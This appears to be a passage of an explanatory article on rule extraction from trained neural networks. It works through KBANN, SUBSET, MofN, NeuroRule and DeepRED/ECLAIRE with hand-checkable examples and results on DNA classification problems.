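# Extracting rules from neural networks by way of their structure: propositional stages, fuzzy-rule equivalents and recursively grown trees

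## What it means to extract rules from a neural network

Rule extraction produces if-then rules, logical formulas or decision trees that describe what a trained neural network computes. A network stores what it has learned as numbers, often a great many, and a bank clerk who inspects them one by one learns almost nothing about why the network approved one loan and refused another. The clerk can read, dispute and correct a rule such as "if income is above 40,000 and the applicant has never defaulted, approve". Thrun gave this motive in the 1990s in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, writing that networks did well in practice but critics kept faulting them for being hard to understand.

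Extracting rules from a network differs from learning them directly from data. A tree-learning program can produce a readable tree from the network's training examples without using the network itself. But Trieu and Son (2026), who present the extraction system xDNN(ASP), point out that such a tree does not explain the network's behaviour. Extracted rules should reproduce the network's answers, including its mistakes.

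### A feedforward network, and the example used throughout

A feedforward network arranges its units in layers and passes numbers in one direction, from the input layer through one or more hidden layers to the output layer. The input layer holds the features of a case (income, age, the brightness of a pixel). Every later unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the result through an activation function f:

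output = f(w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + wn·an + b)

Here a1 to an are the outputs of the previous layer, w1 to wn are the weights and b is the bias. A unit between input and output is a hidden unit. Training adjusts the weights and biases, usually by following the gradient of the error backwards through the layers, until the network's outputs on the training examples are close to the true ones. Without a nonlinear activation function, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. Common choices are the sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, the hyperbolic tangent, which maps it to between −1 and 1, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

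The example network in the following sections has inputs x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 1. Its activation function is ψ(z) = min(1, max(0, z)), which clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Its weights are small whole numbers, chosen rather than trained so that a reader can follow every step by hand.

| Unit | Computes | Weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 (hidden) | ψ(x1 + x2 − 1) | 1 on x1, 1 on x2, 0 on x3 | −1 |
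| h2 (hidden) | ψ(x3 − x2) | 0 on x1, −1 on x2, 1 on x3 | 0 |
| y (output) | ψ(h1 + h2) | 1 on h1, 1 on h2 | 0 |

The network's answer is "yes" when y is at least 0.5 and "no" otherwise. For the input (0.8, 0.6, 0.9), the weighted sum for h1 is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4, which lies between 0 and 1, so h1 = 0.4. The sum for h2 is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so h2 = 0.3. The output is y = ψ(0.4 + 0.3) = 0.7, and the answer is "yes". For the input (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the two hidden sums are −0.3 and −0.2. Both clip to 0, so y is 0 and the answer is "no".

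Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, builds the clipped function from ReLU units as ReLU(ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1)), so the example is equivalent to an ordinary ReLU network. At z = 1.4, for instance, the formula gives 1.4 − 0.4 = 1, which is the correct clipped value.

### The forms a rule can take

A propositional rule combines true-or-false conditions with "and", "or" and "not", as in IF employed AND NOT in default THEN approve. A condition can also compare a number with a constant, because "income is above 40,000" is either true or false for a given applicant. Most extraction methods produce rules of this form, according to a review of 132 of them, *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025; first published in a journal in 2024).

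An M-of-N rule fires when at least M of N listed conditions hold, as in IF at least 2 of {employed, owns a home, has savings} THEN approve. The condition is shorthand for "employed and owns a home, or employed and has savings, or owns a home and has savings". Written out this way, a 5-of-10 rule needs 252 conjunctions. A unit in a neural network can behave similarly. If it has three inputs that are each 0 or 1, a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1.5, its weighted sum is positive exactly when at least two inputs are 1. Ciatto and colleagues suggest that this similarity is why some methods use M-of-N rules to approximate units.

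Oblique rules put a weighted sum of several inputs into a single condition, as in IF income − 3 × repayments > 5,000 THEN approve. They match the arithmetic of a network better than propositional rules do, but people find them harder to understand.

In a fuzzy rule, such as "IF income is high AND debt is low THEN risk is low", the conditions hold to a degree. A membership function assigns each income a degree of "high" between 0 and 1, so an income of 60,000 might be high to degree 0.7. The conclusion then also holds to a degree.

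A decision tree applies one test after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Ciatto and colleagues give a small example with three yes-or-no inputs: the answer is A if Y = 1; otherwise, it is C if X and Z are both 1, and B if not. That one line replaces a table of eight entries, one for each possible input. Every path from the root of a tree to a leaf is an if-then rule, so choosing between a tree, a table and a list of rules is largely a matter of layout.

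### Reading the units, or only the answers

Decompositional extraction derives rules from the network's individual units and weights. It usually finds the conditions on the previous layer under which each hidden and output unit is on, then merges these partial rules into rules that relate the network's inputs to its output. This can take a great deal of computation. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, note that a unit with n two-valued inputs may have 2ⁿ input combinations to examine, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. Someone also has to decide at what activation a unit counts as "on".

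Pedagogical extraction uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier. The method feeds in cases, records the outputs, and fits rules or a tree to the pairs. An eclectic method also examines the network's internals, but uses that information to produce rules that relate inputs directly to outputs, without a separate set of rules for each unit.

Different surveys can put the same method in different classes. Thrun's validity interval analysis tests a proposed rule by propagating its constraints through the layers and using linear programming to check whether they are compatible with the activations. El Mekkaoui and colleagues class it as eclectic. Ciatto and colleagues have no eclectic class and list Thrun's 1993 method as decompositional, because their scheme counts any method that inspects internal parameters, even in part, as decompositional. Nearly half of their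 132 methods are pedagogical.

Researchers disagree about whether rule extraction should use a network's internal structure. Ciatto and colleagues expect decompositional methods, which do use it, to be more precise because they have more information to work with, although these methods are tied to one type of model. El Mekkaoui and colleagues recommend treating deep networks as black boxes, because unit-by-unit extraction assumes that each hidden unit behaves like a true-or-false variable and stands for a meaningful concept. Networks tend to spread a concept over many units and to use each unit for many concepts. Where that happens, a rule for when hidden unit 17 is on may be perfectly correct but meaningless to a reader. This is a serious objection to reading rules off single units. It has less force against methods that don't require individual units to be meaningful, such as a tree whose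 tests only track which segment of its activation function each unit is on.

### How good is a set of extracted rules?

Fidelity is the share of cases on which the rules give the same answer as the network, and accuracy is the share on which they give the true answer. If a network gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no test cases right and the extracted rules agree with it on 95, the accuracy of the rules can be anything from 85% to 95%, depending on whether the five disagreements fall on cases the network had right or wrong. Disagreements that raise accuracy help someone who wants to replace the network, but all five are errors for someone who wants to know what the network does. The fidelity figure also covers only the cases that were tested.

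Rule sets are also judged by size, usually reported as the number of rules and the average number of conditions per rule. Without a limit on size, a rule set can reach 100% fidelity on the training examples by having one rule for each, but such a set explains nothing. El Mekkaoui and colleagues complain that the literature neglects the pruning of extracted rules, although methods that work unit by unit can easily produce hundreds of redundant ones. They also define completeness, the share of cases that the rules cover, and consistency, the extent to which the rules stay the same when the network is retrained.

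### From 1988 to the present

El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first extraction method to 1988. Their tables include one method from that year, Gallant's MACIE, an expert system that used a network as its knowledge base. The system generated if-then rules to justify its conclusions, though nobody had stored rules in it. The chronology of Ciatto and colleagues lists a different method for 1988, by Saito and Nakano, and begins with general tree-learning programs from 1984 and 1986, which a user can train on a network's outputs as easily as on data.

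The field grew quickly in the 1990s. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle published the taxonomy behind the three labels above in 1995, and the 1996 NIPS conference had a workshop on the subject. Reviews differ on when the field declined. El Mekkaoui and colleagues place the decline after the 1990s and suspect a general loss of interest in neural networks. Ciatto and colleagues list 42 extraction methods from the 1990s, 42 from 2000 to 2009, only 9 from 2010 to 2019, and 35 from 2020 to 2023, which puts the decline after 2009. Their list also includes methods for other opaque models, such as support vector machines, which probably explains part of the later date. The reviews agree that the field revived because deep learning made neural networks popular again and renewed interest in understanding them.

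Most of the methods that predate the revival are for small networks. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found 89 papers with 81 distinct methods, most of which suit networks of at most three hidden layers. All but three of the 81 are meant to explain the whole network rather than a single decision. Their review excludes fuzzy rules. The methods are also difficult to reuse, since Ciatto and colleagues could find runnable software for only 27 of the 132 extraction methods they surveyed, and only ten of those were reusable libraries.

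*NeuroRule* (2026), which explains networks by evolving rule sets, has the same name as a much older method in the 2023 review. Trieu and Son published their system in January 2026 with experiments on two synthetic datasets, so the evidence for it is still limited.

### Three routes tied to the network's structure

Staged extraction treats each hidden unit, or a condition on its activation, as a propositional variable. It finds rules for the answer in terms of the last hidden layer, then rules for those hidden-layer conditions in terms of the layer before, and so on down to the inputs. Substitution then removes the intermediate terms by replacing each hidden-unit variable with the rules for when that unit is on. Trieu and Son's system also works layer by layer, but it keeps the hidden-unit conditions in its final rules so that a reader can see which units contribute to a prediction.

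Fuzzy-rule methods start from the mathematical claim that, for certain activation functions, a network and a suitable set of fuzzy rules are the same function. Where this can be proved, the rules match the network exactly, and the open question is whether people can understand them.

Growing a decision tree recursively means choosing a test, splitting the inputs by it, and repeating the procedure within each part. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, the best-known early version. TREPAN is pedagogical because it uses only the network's outputs for chosen inputs. Other methods take the tests from the network's weights, and their trees can match the network exactly.

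### Where prior knowledge can enter

Prior knowledge here means rules, concepts or constraints that a person supplies and that the training data need not contain. It can be built into the network's design before training. The KBANN and CILP systems do this by turning logical rules into units and connections that training then refines. In *Neural-Symbolic Computing*, d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019) count both among the most influential systems of their kind. Knowledge can also enter as data. Ciatto and colleagues describe methods that convert symbolic knowledge into arrays of numbers and feed these to an otherwise ordinary network.

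During training, the usual place is the loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small:

total loss = error on the data + λ × violation of the rules

For the rule "never approve an applicant under 18", the violation term for each such applicant can be the network's approval score, which is 0 when the network refuses outright. The constant λ sets the weight of a violation relative to an ordinary error. This discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, because the network may still break the rule where doing so fits the data sufficiently better.

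A person can supply the vocabulary for the rules during extraction. Trieu and Son describe an earlier method that trains small extra networks to map the main network's activations to concepts people have defined, so that the rules can be written in terms of those concepts. Someone, usually an expert in the field, must first label examples of each concept. A person who wants fuzzy rules may likewise decide beforehand what counts as "high".

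Ciatto and colleagues propose joining these entry points into a loop, in which one trains a network, extracts its rules, corrects the ones that look wrong, puts the corrected rules back in and trains again. They compare this to debugging a program, except that nobody can edit a trained network line by line. They report no trial of the loop.

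## Turning rules into a network and reading them back

A rule extracted from a neural network is of little use if nobody knows what the hidden units in it stand for. Around 1990, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik at the University of Wisconsin addressed this by assigning each hidden unit a meaning before training. Their system, KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), takes a person's rules, builds a network with a unit for each conclusion, and trains it on examples. A second program then extracts the corrected rules from the trained network. Kurfess, in *Neural Networks and Structured Knowledge*, calls the conversion and training "rule refinement" because it starts with the person's rules and uses the data to correct them.

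### From rules to weights

KBANN accepts propositional rules without cycles, so no conclusion may depend on itself, even indirectly. Towell and Shavlik, in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994), set out the translation. Facts become input units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units and final conclusions become output units. Every hidden or output unit has a sigmoid activation function and a threshold θ, which is the bias b of the earlier formula with its sign reversed:

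activation = 1 / (1 + e^−(weighted sum − θ))

For a rule whose conditions must all hold, P of them positive and the rest negated, KBANN sets:

weight = ω on each positive condition, −ω on each negated one; θ = (P − ½)ω

For a conclusion that any one of several conditions is enough to establish, it sets:

weight = ω on each condition; θ = ½ω

Towell and Shavlik usually used ω = 4, a value they found by trial. The rule "h if a and b and not c" then has weights of 4, 4 and −4, and its threshold is 1.5 × 4 = 6 because it has two positive conditions.

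| a | b | c | Weighted sum − θ | Activation of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 − 6 = −10 | 0.00005 |

So h is nearly on when the rule holds and nearly off when even one condition fails. The difference between nearly on and fully on matters when units feed into other units. If two units are each at 0.88, their conjunction has a weighted sum of 7.05 against a threshold of 6, and its activation is 0.74. A conjunction of two units at 0.74 reaches only 0.48, which is below one half when it should be above. With ω = 8 the same third-level unit would be at 0.97, so a deep set of rules needs larger weights than a shallow one.

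A single unit can't always represent two long rules for the same conclusion. Suppose Y follows from conditions 1, 2 and 3 together, and also from 4, 5, 6 and 7 together. If the weights of 1 to 3 add up to more than the threshold θ, and so do those of 4 to 7, then all seven add up to more than 2θ. Splitting the seven conditions into {1, 3, 4, 7} and {2, 5, 6} therefore leaves at least one set whose weights add up to more than θ, and that set turns Y on even though neither rule holds. To avoid this, KBANN gives each rule its own hidden unit and joins the two units with a disjunction.

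With only these links, training could change the importance of the conditions a person had written but could not add one the person had left out. KBANN therefore adds input units for features that an expert thinks relevant, puts zero-weight links between all units at neighbouring levels, and adds a tiny random number to every weight. The user can also ask for spare hidden units. If the user is certain of a rule, they can mark it as "definitional", so that its unit gets no extra links and training does not change its weights.

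Training uses ordinary backpropagation, except that Towell and Shavlik replaced the usual squared error with cross-entropy error. The untrained network already gives confident answers, some of them wrong. Under squared error, the correction to an output unit with activation a contains the factor a(1 − a), which is close to 0 when a is close to 0 or 1, so training barely corrects a unit that is confidently wrong. Cross-entropy error cancels this factor.

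### Searching the weights of one unit

One can read rules back out of a network by assuming that every unit is either fully on or fully off. Each link then contributes its whole weight or nothing, and extraction becomes a search, unit by unit, for sets of incoming links that push the sum over the threshold whatever the other links contribute. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, state this assumption and note that most extraction methods of the time relied on it. Because activations are never negative, a link with a negative weight can only lower the sum, so it can appear in a rule only as a "not", which shrinks the search considerably.

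Fu's *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (1991) introduced KT, a search of this kind that finds rules that confirm a conclusion and rules that disconfirm it. Fu demonstrated it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. SUBSET is Towell and Shavlik's version of the same approach. It first looks for sets of positive links whose weights together exceed the threshold. For each such set, it then finds the smallest sets of negative links that would stop the sum from exceeding the threshold, and writes a rule requiring every input in the positive set to be true and at least one input in each negative set to be false.

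Take a unit with inputs p, q, r and s, weights 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 and 0.2, and a threshold of 9. No single link is enough, since the largest weight is 6.1. Any two of the first three are enough, with sums of 11.9, 12.0 and 12.1, while s adds too little to help any one of them over the line. SUBSET therefore gives three rules:

- IF p AND q THEN the unit is on
- IF p AND r THEN the unit is on
- IF q AND r THEN the unit is on

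Searching every subset takes too much computation, because the number of subsets doubles with each extra link and a hidden unit in one of Towell and Shavlik's networks could have 228 inputs. A more efficient search would not fully solve this, because a unit that behaves like a large M-of-N rule still needs a very long list of conjunctions. Practical versions therefore limit the search. Saito and Nakano's 1988 method, which also searches for such combinations, allowed at most four conditions in a rule and still produced more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 output units. SUBSET limits the number of subsets it collects for each unit.

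### The MofN algorithm

The three rules above share a pattern that is hard to see in a list of conjunctions. Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET kept producing such lists and wrote an algorithm that looks for M-of-N rules directly. They first published it as NofM, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), and later renamed it MofN. The algorithm treats links with similar weights as interchangeable, so it only has to count how many in a group are on. It works as follows on the unit with weights 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 and 0.2.

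1. Cluster the weights. The program repeatedly merges the two closest groups and stops when no two are within 0.25 of each other. Here 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1 form one group and 0.2 stays alone.
2. Replace every weight by the average of its group. The weights become 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 and 0.2.
3. Eliminate groups that make no difference. The large group can contribute 0, 6, 12 or 18, and adding 0.2 never carries any of these totals across 9, so the link from s goes. Where such arithmetic doesn't settle the matter, the program switches off one group at a time on every training example and deletes any group whose absence never turns the unit on or off.
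4. Retrain the biases with the weights frozen. The earlier steps may have changed when units come on, and backpropagation now shifts the thresholds to compensate. The program also makes the sigmoid at least five times steeper, so that units behave more like switches. In this example the threshold can stay at 9.
5. Extract a rule from what remains: the unit is on if 6.0 × (the number of p, q and r that are true) > 9.
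6. Simplify. Since 9 / 6.0 = 1.5, the rule becomes "at least 2 of {p, q, r}".

Step 6 takes more work when several groups remain. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit that is on when 5.1 × (the number true among B, C, D and E) + 3.5 × (the number true among X, Y and Z) exceeds 10. The program turns this into three rules: at least 2 of {B, C, D, E}; at least 1 of {B, C, D, E} and at least 2 of {X, Y, Z}; or all of {X, Y, Z}. If removing the weights would take more than five rules, the program keeps the weighted sum.

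Towell and Shavlik estimate that the running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, whereas SUBSET's grows exponentially. The estimate is rough because nobody can predict how long the retraining in step 4 will take. The faster method is also somewhat less faithful to the network, because step 3 removes weak links that each look negligible but can together change whether a unit activates.

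### Two problems from molecular biology

Towell and Shavlik tested all this on two DNA problems, chosen because each had both classified examples and a roughly correct set of rules from biologists.

A promoter is a short stretch of DNA just before a gene, where the protein RNA polymerase binds. The data consist of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long, and the network has four input units per letter. Under the 14 supplied rules, a promoter must have the right "contact" and the right "conformation" (the twist of the DNA). Contact depends on particular letters in two regions, called minus-35 and minus-10 after their distance from the start of the gene. The rules require exact matches and reject all 106 sequences, so they are right 50% of the time.

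The other problem comes from *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes* (Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik, 1991). A cell cuts superfluous pieces out of its genetic message before making a protein, and the task is to recognise the two kinds of boundary, or splice junction, where it cuts. The data set contains 3,190 sequences of 60 letters, and half of the sequences have no boundary at the centre. Most of the experiments used a random 1,000 sequences. The supplied rules (21 or 23, depending on the paper) get 61% right, mainly by answering "neither". They recognise 40% of one kind of boundary and only 3% of the other.

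In 1994, Towell and Shavlik tested whether the supplied rules improve the network by comparing KBANN with six programs that learn from examples alone, including an ordinary network, a decision-tree learner and a nearest-neighbour method. KBANN made fewer errors than all six on both problems, although its lead over the ordinary network on splice junctions was marginal. Its advantage was largest with small training sets, where its error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's. On promoters, KBANN needed only about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. In a separate comparison using the largest splice-junction training set, KBANN's error rate was about two points higher than the ordinary network's. Towell and Shavlik suggest, plausibly, that the rules kept the network close to the biologists'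 solution even when there were enough data to support a better one.

They also tested which part of the knowledge helped. Networks with KBANN's layout but random starting weights did worse than KBANN and no better than ordinary networks. Ordinary networks that started with links mainly from the inputs named in the rules did better than fully connected ones, but significantly worse than KBANN. KBANN's advantage seems to require both the choice of inputs and the ready-made intermediate conclusions.

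The 1993 comparison evaluated the extracted rules with ten repetitions of tenfold cross-validation, which tests each example on a network trained without it. It compared MofN with SUBSET; C4.5, which builds decision trees from data alone; LINUS, which gives C4.5 the supplied rules as extra features; and EITHER, which edits the supplied rules directly. On promoters, MofN's rules were significantly more accurate than those of every competitor, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the networks. On splice junctions, the larger dataset, MofN, C4.5, LINUS and the networks did not differ significantly, so C4.5 did about as well without using the network or the biologists' rules. SUBSET was much less accurate, and EITHER has no splice-junction result because it can't handle negated conditions.

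Towell and Shavlik also measured fidelity, on the training examples:

| Agreement with the network | SUBSET | MofN |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters, all cases | 87% | 99% |
| Promoters, where the network is right | 90% | 98% |
| Promoters, where the network is wrong | 24% | 10% |
| Splice junctions, all cases | 86% | 93% |
| Splice junctions, where the network is right | 87% | 95% |
| Splice junctions, where the network is wrong | 38% | 31% |

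The 99% is slightly too high to be an average of 98% and 10%, so one of these figures must be a little off. The rules reproduce few of the network's mistakes, even though the overall figures look excellent. The 10% figure for promoters probably comes from only a handful of cases, because the networks made few errors on promoters they had trained on. Still, someone who wants to know why a network got a particular sequence wrong will usually find that the extracted rules classify it correctly.

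Towell and Shavlik think that extraction severely prunes a network, removing links that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. In early tests, the promoter rules were more accurate than the networks they came from. Their best evidence is that this gap closed when they trained the networks in a way that reduced overfitting. The networks improved, while the rules stayed about as accurate as before.

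The size difference is large. SUBSET produced an average of 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. From a promoter network with about 3,000 links, trained on all 106 examples, MofN produced nine rules. One of them turns minus-35 on when at least three of five named letters are in their places. Another is harder going: minus-35 is also on when

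4.0 × (matches among five letters) + 1.5 × (matches among three others) − 1.5 × (matches among five more) > 10

Five of the nine rules are weighted sums like this one, which step 6 could not simplify. Towell and Shavlik call the set "somewhat murky", though far clearer than the network. They judged comprehensibility by counting rules and conditions and by reading the rules, and they reported no test with biologists as readers.

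### Do the units keep their names?

The nine rules are readable only because their conclusions have names. "Minus-10" and "minus-35" are meaningful to a biologist, and KBANN can match each name to its unit because it created the units. Saito and Nakano started from a network without such names and had to write rules directly from inputs to outputs. The names stay accurate only if the units play the same role after training, so the method's second assumption is that training does not significantly change what units mean.

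In 1991 Towell and Shavlik wrote that their trained networks supported both this assumption and the assumption that units are either on or off, but they gave no measurements. Two years later they were more cautious, calling the units' meanings "usually" quite stable and citing earlier work by Sutton that casts doubt on this as a general rule. The promoter rules offer some evidence that the meanings are stable. Training could have linked the minus-10 unit to any of the 57 positions, yet every condition in its extracted rules lies in the stretch of DNA covered by the original rules. The same is true of minus-35. The extracted rules mostly confirm the letters that the biologists had listed, while tolerating some mismatches. Conformation does not appear in the extracted rules because the network had learned to ignore it. EITHER also dropped the conformation rules and LINUS seldom used them, so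 their absence probably reflects the data rather than the MofN method.

The 1994 paper describes a way to keep meanings from shifting during training, by adding a penalty to the error that grows as each weight moves away from its starting value. The penalty somewhat limits how well the network can fit the examples. The paper's experiments did not use it.

The on-or-off assumption can fail even in a tiny network. In the example network from the introduction, the input (0.8, 0.6, 0.9) gives hidden activations of 0.4 and 0.3 and an output of 0.7, which means "yes". If hidden units count as on from 0.5 upwards, both are off, so the output unit's rule, "h1 or h2", gives "no". The two weak activations were enough together to produce a "yes", but treating each one as true or false discards their sizes.

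Towell and Shavlik consider the assumption harmless because one can always make the sigmoid steeper, as step 4 does. This pushes units towards 0 or 1, but the altered network may not give the same answers as the original, so their agreement has to be measured. MofN's 93% and 99% agreement with the original networks suggests that little went wrong on the DNA problems, where the inputs are exactly 0 or 1 and the hidden units started out close to those values. Networks with random starting weights lack this advantage and, according to the 1991 paper, violate the method's assumptions.

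### When the supplied rules are wrong or incomplete

The promoter rules helped even though they were useless as a classifier, so KBANN doesn't need correct rules. To test how much error it can tolerate, Towell and Shavlik introduced errors into the promoter rules and compared the resulting networks with ordinary networks.

Adding irrelevant conditions to the rules did little harm. KBANN stayed ahead of an ordinary network even with one irrelevant condition for every two real ones. Deleting rules did more harm, and KBANN kept its lead only while no more than about 10% of them were missing. Reversing conditions, so that "A" became "not A", did the most harm, and KBANN fell behind when 30% were reversed. Adding whole random rules hardly mattered, but that test was easy because a random rule with four conditions matches only about one DNA sequence in 256, so most of the added rules never applied.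 Towell and Shavlik advise including a rule that might be useful and leaving out one that is definitely false.

A second set of tests, from the 1993 paper, gave less reassuring results. It used two artificial problems with known rules. Each has 432 possible cases, described by six features such as head shape and jacket colour. In one, four simple rules define the class, and in the other, a case belongs to the class if exactly two of six conditions hold. Towell and Shavlik corrupted the correct rules, built networks from them, and enlarged the training set until the network and the extracted rules classified all 432 cases correctly.

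With the four simple rules, MofN recovered the original rules exactly after four of the five kinds of corruption, and added a few useless conditions after the fifth. It usually did so with fewer examples than the network itself needed, which fits the pruning explanation. SUBSET failed completely in one case. On the "exactly two" problem, 7 of 15 corruptions left the network unable to learn even its training examples. Replacing a single required condition with an irrelevant one was enough to cause this. An ordinary network with random starting weights learned this problem reliably from 47% of the cases, so starting with slightly wrong rules was worse than starting with none. Towell and Shavlik had hoped that the network would discard incorrect rules, but training got stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights from which every small change makes the error worse.

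The supplied rules may also have no conclusion that corresponds to a concept the network needs. Training then tends to alter an existing unit to cover that concept, and the unit's name misleads whoever reads the extracted rule. Towell and Shavlik suggest at least flagging such rules for review. Spare hidden units would reduce the problem, but they have no names, so readers must work out what they represent when a rule mentions them.

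## Chaining rules through the layers of a deep network

The hidden units in most trained networks have no names, because the networks weren't built from rules. Staged extraction can still use unnamed units, because substitution removes them from the rules before a person reads the result. It only needs thresholds that make a condition such as "h17 is above 0.5" either true or false. But thresholds discard information, and substitution can produce an enormous number of rules.

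### The example network as a logical formula

Suppose that every input and unit in the introduction's example network counts as true from 0.5 upwards. When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, h1 = ψ(x1 + x2 − 1) is 1 only if x1 and x2 are both 1. Similarly, h2 = ψ(x3 − x2) is 1 only if x3 is 1 and x2 is 0, and y is 1 if either hidden unit is. In logical form:

h1 = x1 AND x2
h2 = x3 AND NOT x2
y = h1 OR h2

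Substituting the first two lines into the last gives y = (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND NOT x2), which simplifies to "if x2 then x1, else x3". This rule is correct for all eight combinations of 0s and 1s. So x2 selects which of the other two inputs determines y, which is hard to see in the table of weights.

The formula is less reliable for inputs between 0 and 1. At (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), the network computes h1 = 0.2, h2 = 0 and y = 0.2, so it answers "no". Rounding makes all three inputs true, so the formula gives "yes". The error comes from the rule for h1, which requires only that x1 and x2 each be at least 0.5. The unit itself reaches 0.5 only when x1 + x2 is at least 1.5, a much stronger condition. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula disagrees with the network on 5/24 of them, or about 21%, always by giving "yes" where the network gives "no".

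Errors can also cancel out. The input (0.8, 0.6, 0.9) leaves both hidden units below 0.5. With the inputs rounded, the formula wrongly treats h1 as on but still gives the network's answer, "yes". High fidelity at the output therefore doesn't show that the intermediate rules are right.

More thresholds would reduce the error. The line x1 + x2 = 1.5 runs diagonally, and conditions on single inputs can only follow it in steps. Smaller steps fit the line better but need more rules.

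### A few activation values per unit

Lu, Setiono and Liu's *NeuroRule* (1995), a different system from the 2026 one of the same name, works on networks with one hidden layer. It tries to make the network very small before extracting rules, by training with a penalty that pushes weights towards 0 and then pruning weak links.

The pruning test relies on a limit to how much deleting a link can change an output. Suppose every output is within η1 of its target. Deleting a link of weight w from a 0-or-1 input changes the hidden unit's activation by at most |w|, because the hyperbolic tangent has a slope of at most 1. If v is the weight from that hidden unit to an output, the output changes by at most |v × w| / 4, because the sigmoid has a slope of at most ¼. If this bound is at most η2, and η1 + η2 is below 0.5, the output stays on the correct side of 0.5. This guarantee holds only when one link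 is deleted, so the program retrains after each round of pruning and checks the accuracy.

Next, the program clusters the activations of each hidden unit. It puts an activation into the nearest cluster if that cluster is within a distance ε, and otherwise starts a new one. It then replaces each activation with its cluster's average and checks whether the network is still accurate enough. If not, it reduces ε and repeats the clustering. This distorts the activations less than rounding them to on or off, since a unit can keep three or four values.

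Lu, Setiono and Liu demonstrated the method on 1,000 artificial records of people with nine attributes, including age, salary and commission. A person belongs to Group A if their salary falls in a certain range, which depends on whether they are under 40, from 40 to 59, or 60 and over. Pruning reduced the network from 386 links to 17 and from four hidden units to three. Clustering left these units with 3, 2 and 3 values, so the program could list all 18 combinations and compute the output for each. Three rules described the combinations that lead to Group A. Other rules described which inputs produce each hidden value, and substituting them into the first three gave rules that predict Group A from the inputs. Lu, Setiono and Liu discarded one of these because it required an age both under 40 and at least 60. The remaining four match the true definition of Group A exactly, although one only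 repeats part of another.

C4.5rules, which derives rules from decision trees grown on the data alone, needed eight rules for Group A. That comparison favours NeuroRule, because the network received salary and age already divided into intervals whose edges coincide with the thresholds in the definition. C4.5rules had to find the thresholds itself and produced values such as 98,469 instead of 100,000. Across the eight classification problems that Lu, Setiono and Liu report, C4.5 was more accurate than the pruned network on four, less accurate on three and equal on one.

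The table of combinations is also practical only for tiny networks. Twenty hidden units with three values each would need about 3.5 billion rows.

### Decision trees between the layers

CRED, which Sato and Tsukimoto introduced in 2001, replaces the table with decision trees. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes two rounds of tree-growing. The first round grows a tree that predicts the network's output from the hidden activations, with conditions such as "h1 > 0.43" at its branches. The second grows trees that predict from the inputs whether each condition holds. The tree learner chooses the thresholds from the data and ignores combinations of activations that never occur.

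CRED handles only one hidden layer. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED*, extended it to deeper networks in 2016. DeepRED works backwards from the output:

1. Grow a tree that predicts one of the network's output classes from the last hidden layer, and turn its branches into rules.
2. For every condition in those rules, grow a tree that predicts from the layer before whether the condition holds.
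3. Repeat until the conditions are about the inputs.
4. Substitute the rules into one another and delete those that are impossible or redundant.

According to *Explaining Explanations* (2018), DeepRED uses the C4.5 tree learner and an earlier method, RxREN, to prune inputs the network doesn't need. Even so, step 4 can be overwhelming, because replacing a condition by several alternatives means multiplying out brackets:

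(a OR b) AND (c OR d) = (a AND c) OR (a AND d) OR (b AND c) OR (b AND d)

Suppose a rule has three conditions on hidden units, and each condition can hold in four alternative ways, each of which is a rule with two conditions on the layer below. Substituting every combination of these alternatives gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules of six conditions each. If those conditions also have four alternatives each, every one of the 64 rules becomes 4⁶ = 4,096 rules one layer further down, for a total of 262,144. Many of these will contradict themselves or duplicate others, but the program has to generate them before it can delete them.

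REM-D, a later version of DeepRED, uses the newer C5.0 tree learner and, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe, merges rules as it generates them instead of waiting until it has processed every layer. This saves memory, but the multiplication remains. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that both methods' running time still grows exponentially in the worst case. They also attribute the erratic size of the rule sets to the multiplication. Decision trees can change a lot when the training data change slightly, and multiplying several such trees together magnifies the differences.

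### Substituting a whole rule at once

ECLAIRE, the method that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose instead, grows one tree for all the conditions of a rule together. It needs a trained network, a set of inputs and a tree learner, and works as follows:

1. Run the network on every training input and record its answer.
2. For each hidden layer, grow a tree that predicts this answer from the layer's activations, and turn the tree into rules.
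3. For each rule, mark every training input as "true" if it satisfies all the rule's conditions and "false" otherwise.
4. Grow a tree that predicts the mark from the original inputs.
5. Turn each branch that ends in "true" into a final rule, with the answer of the rule from step 2.

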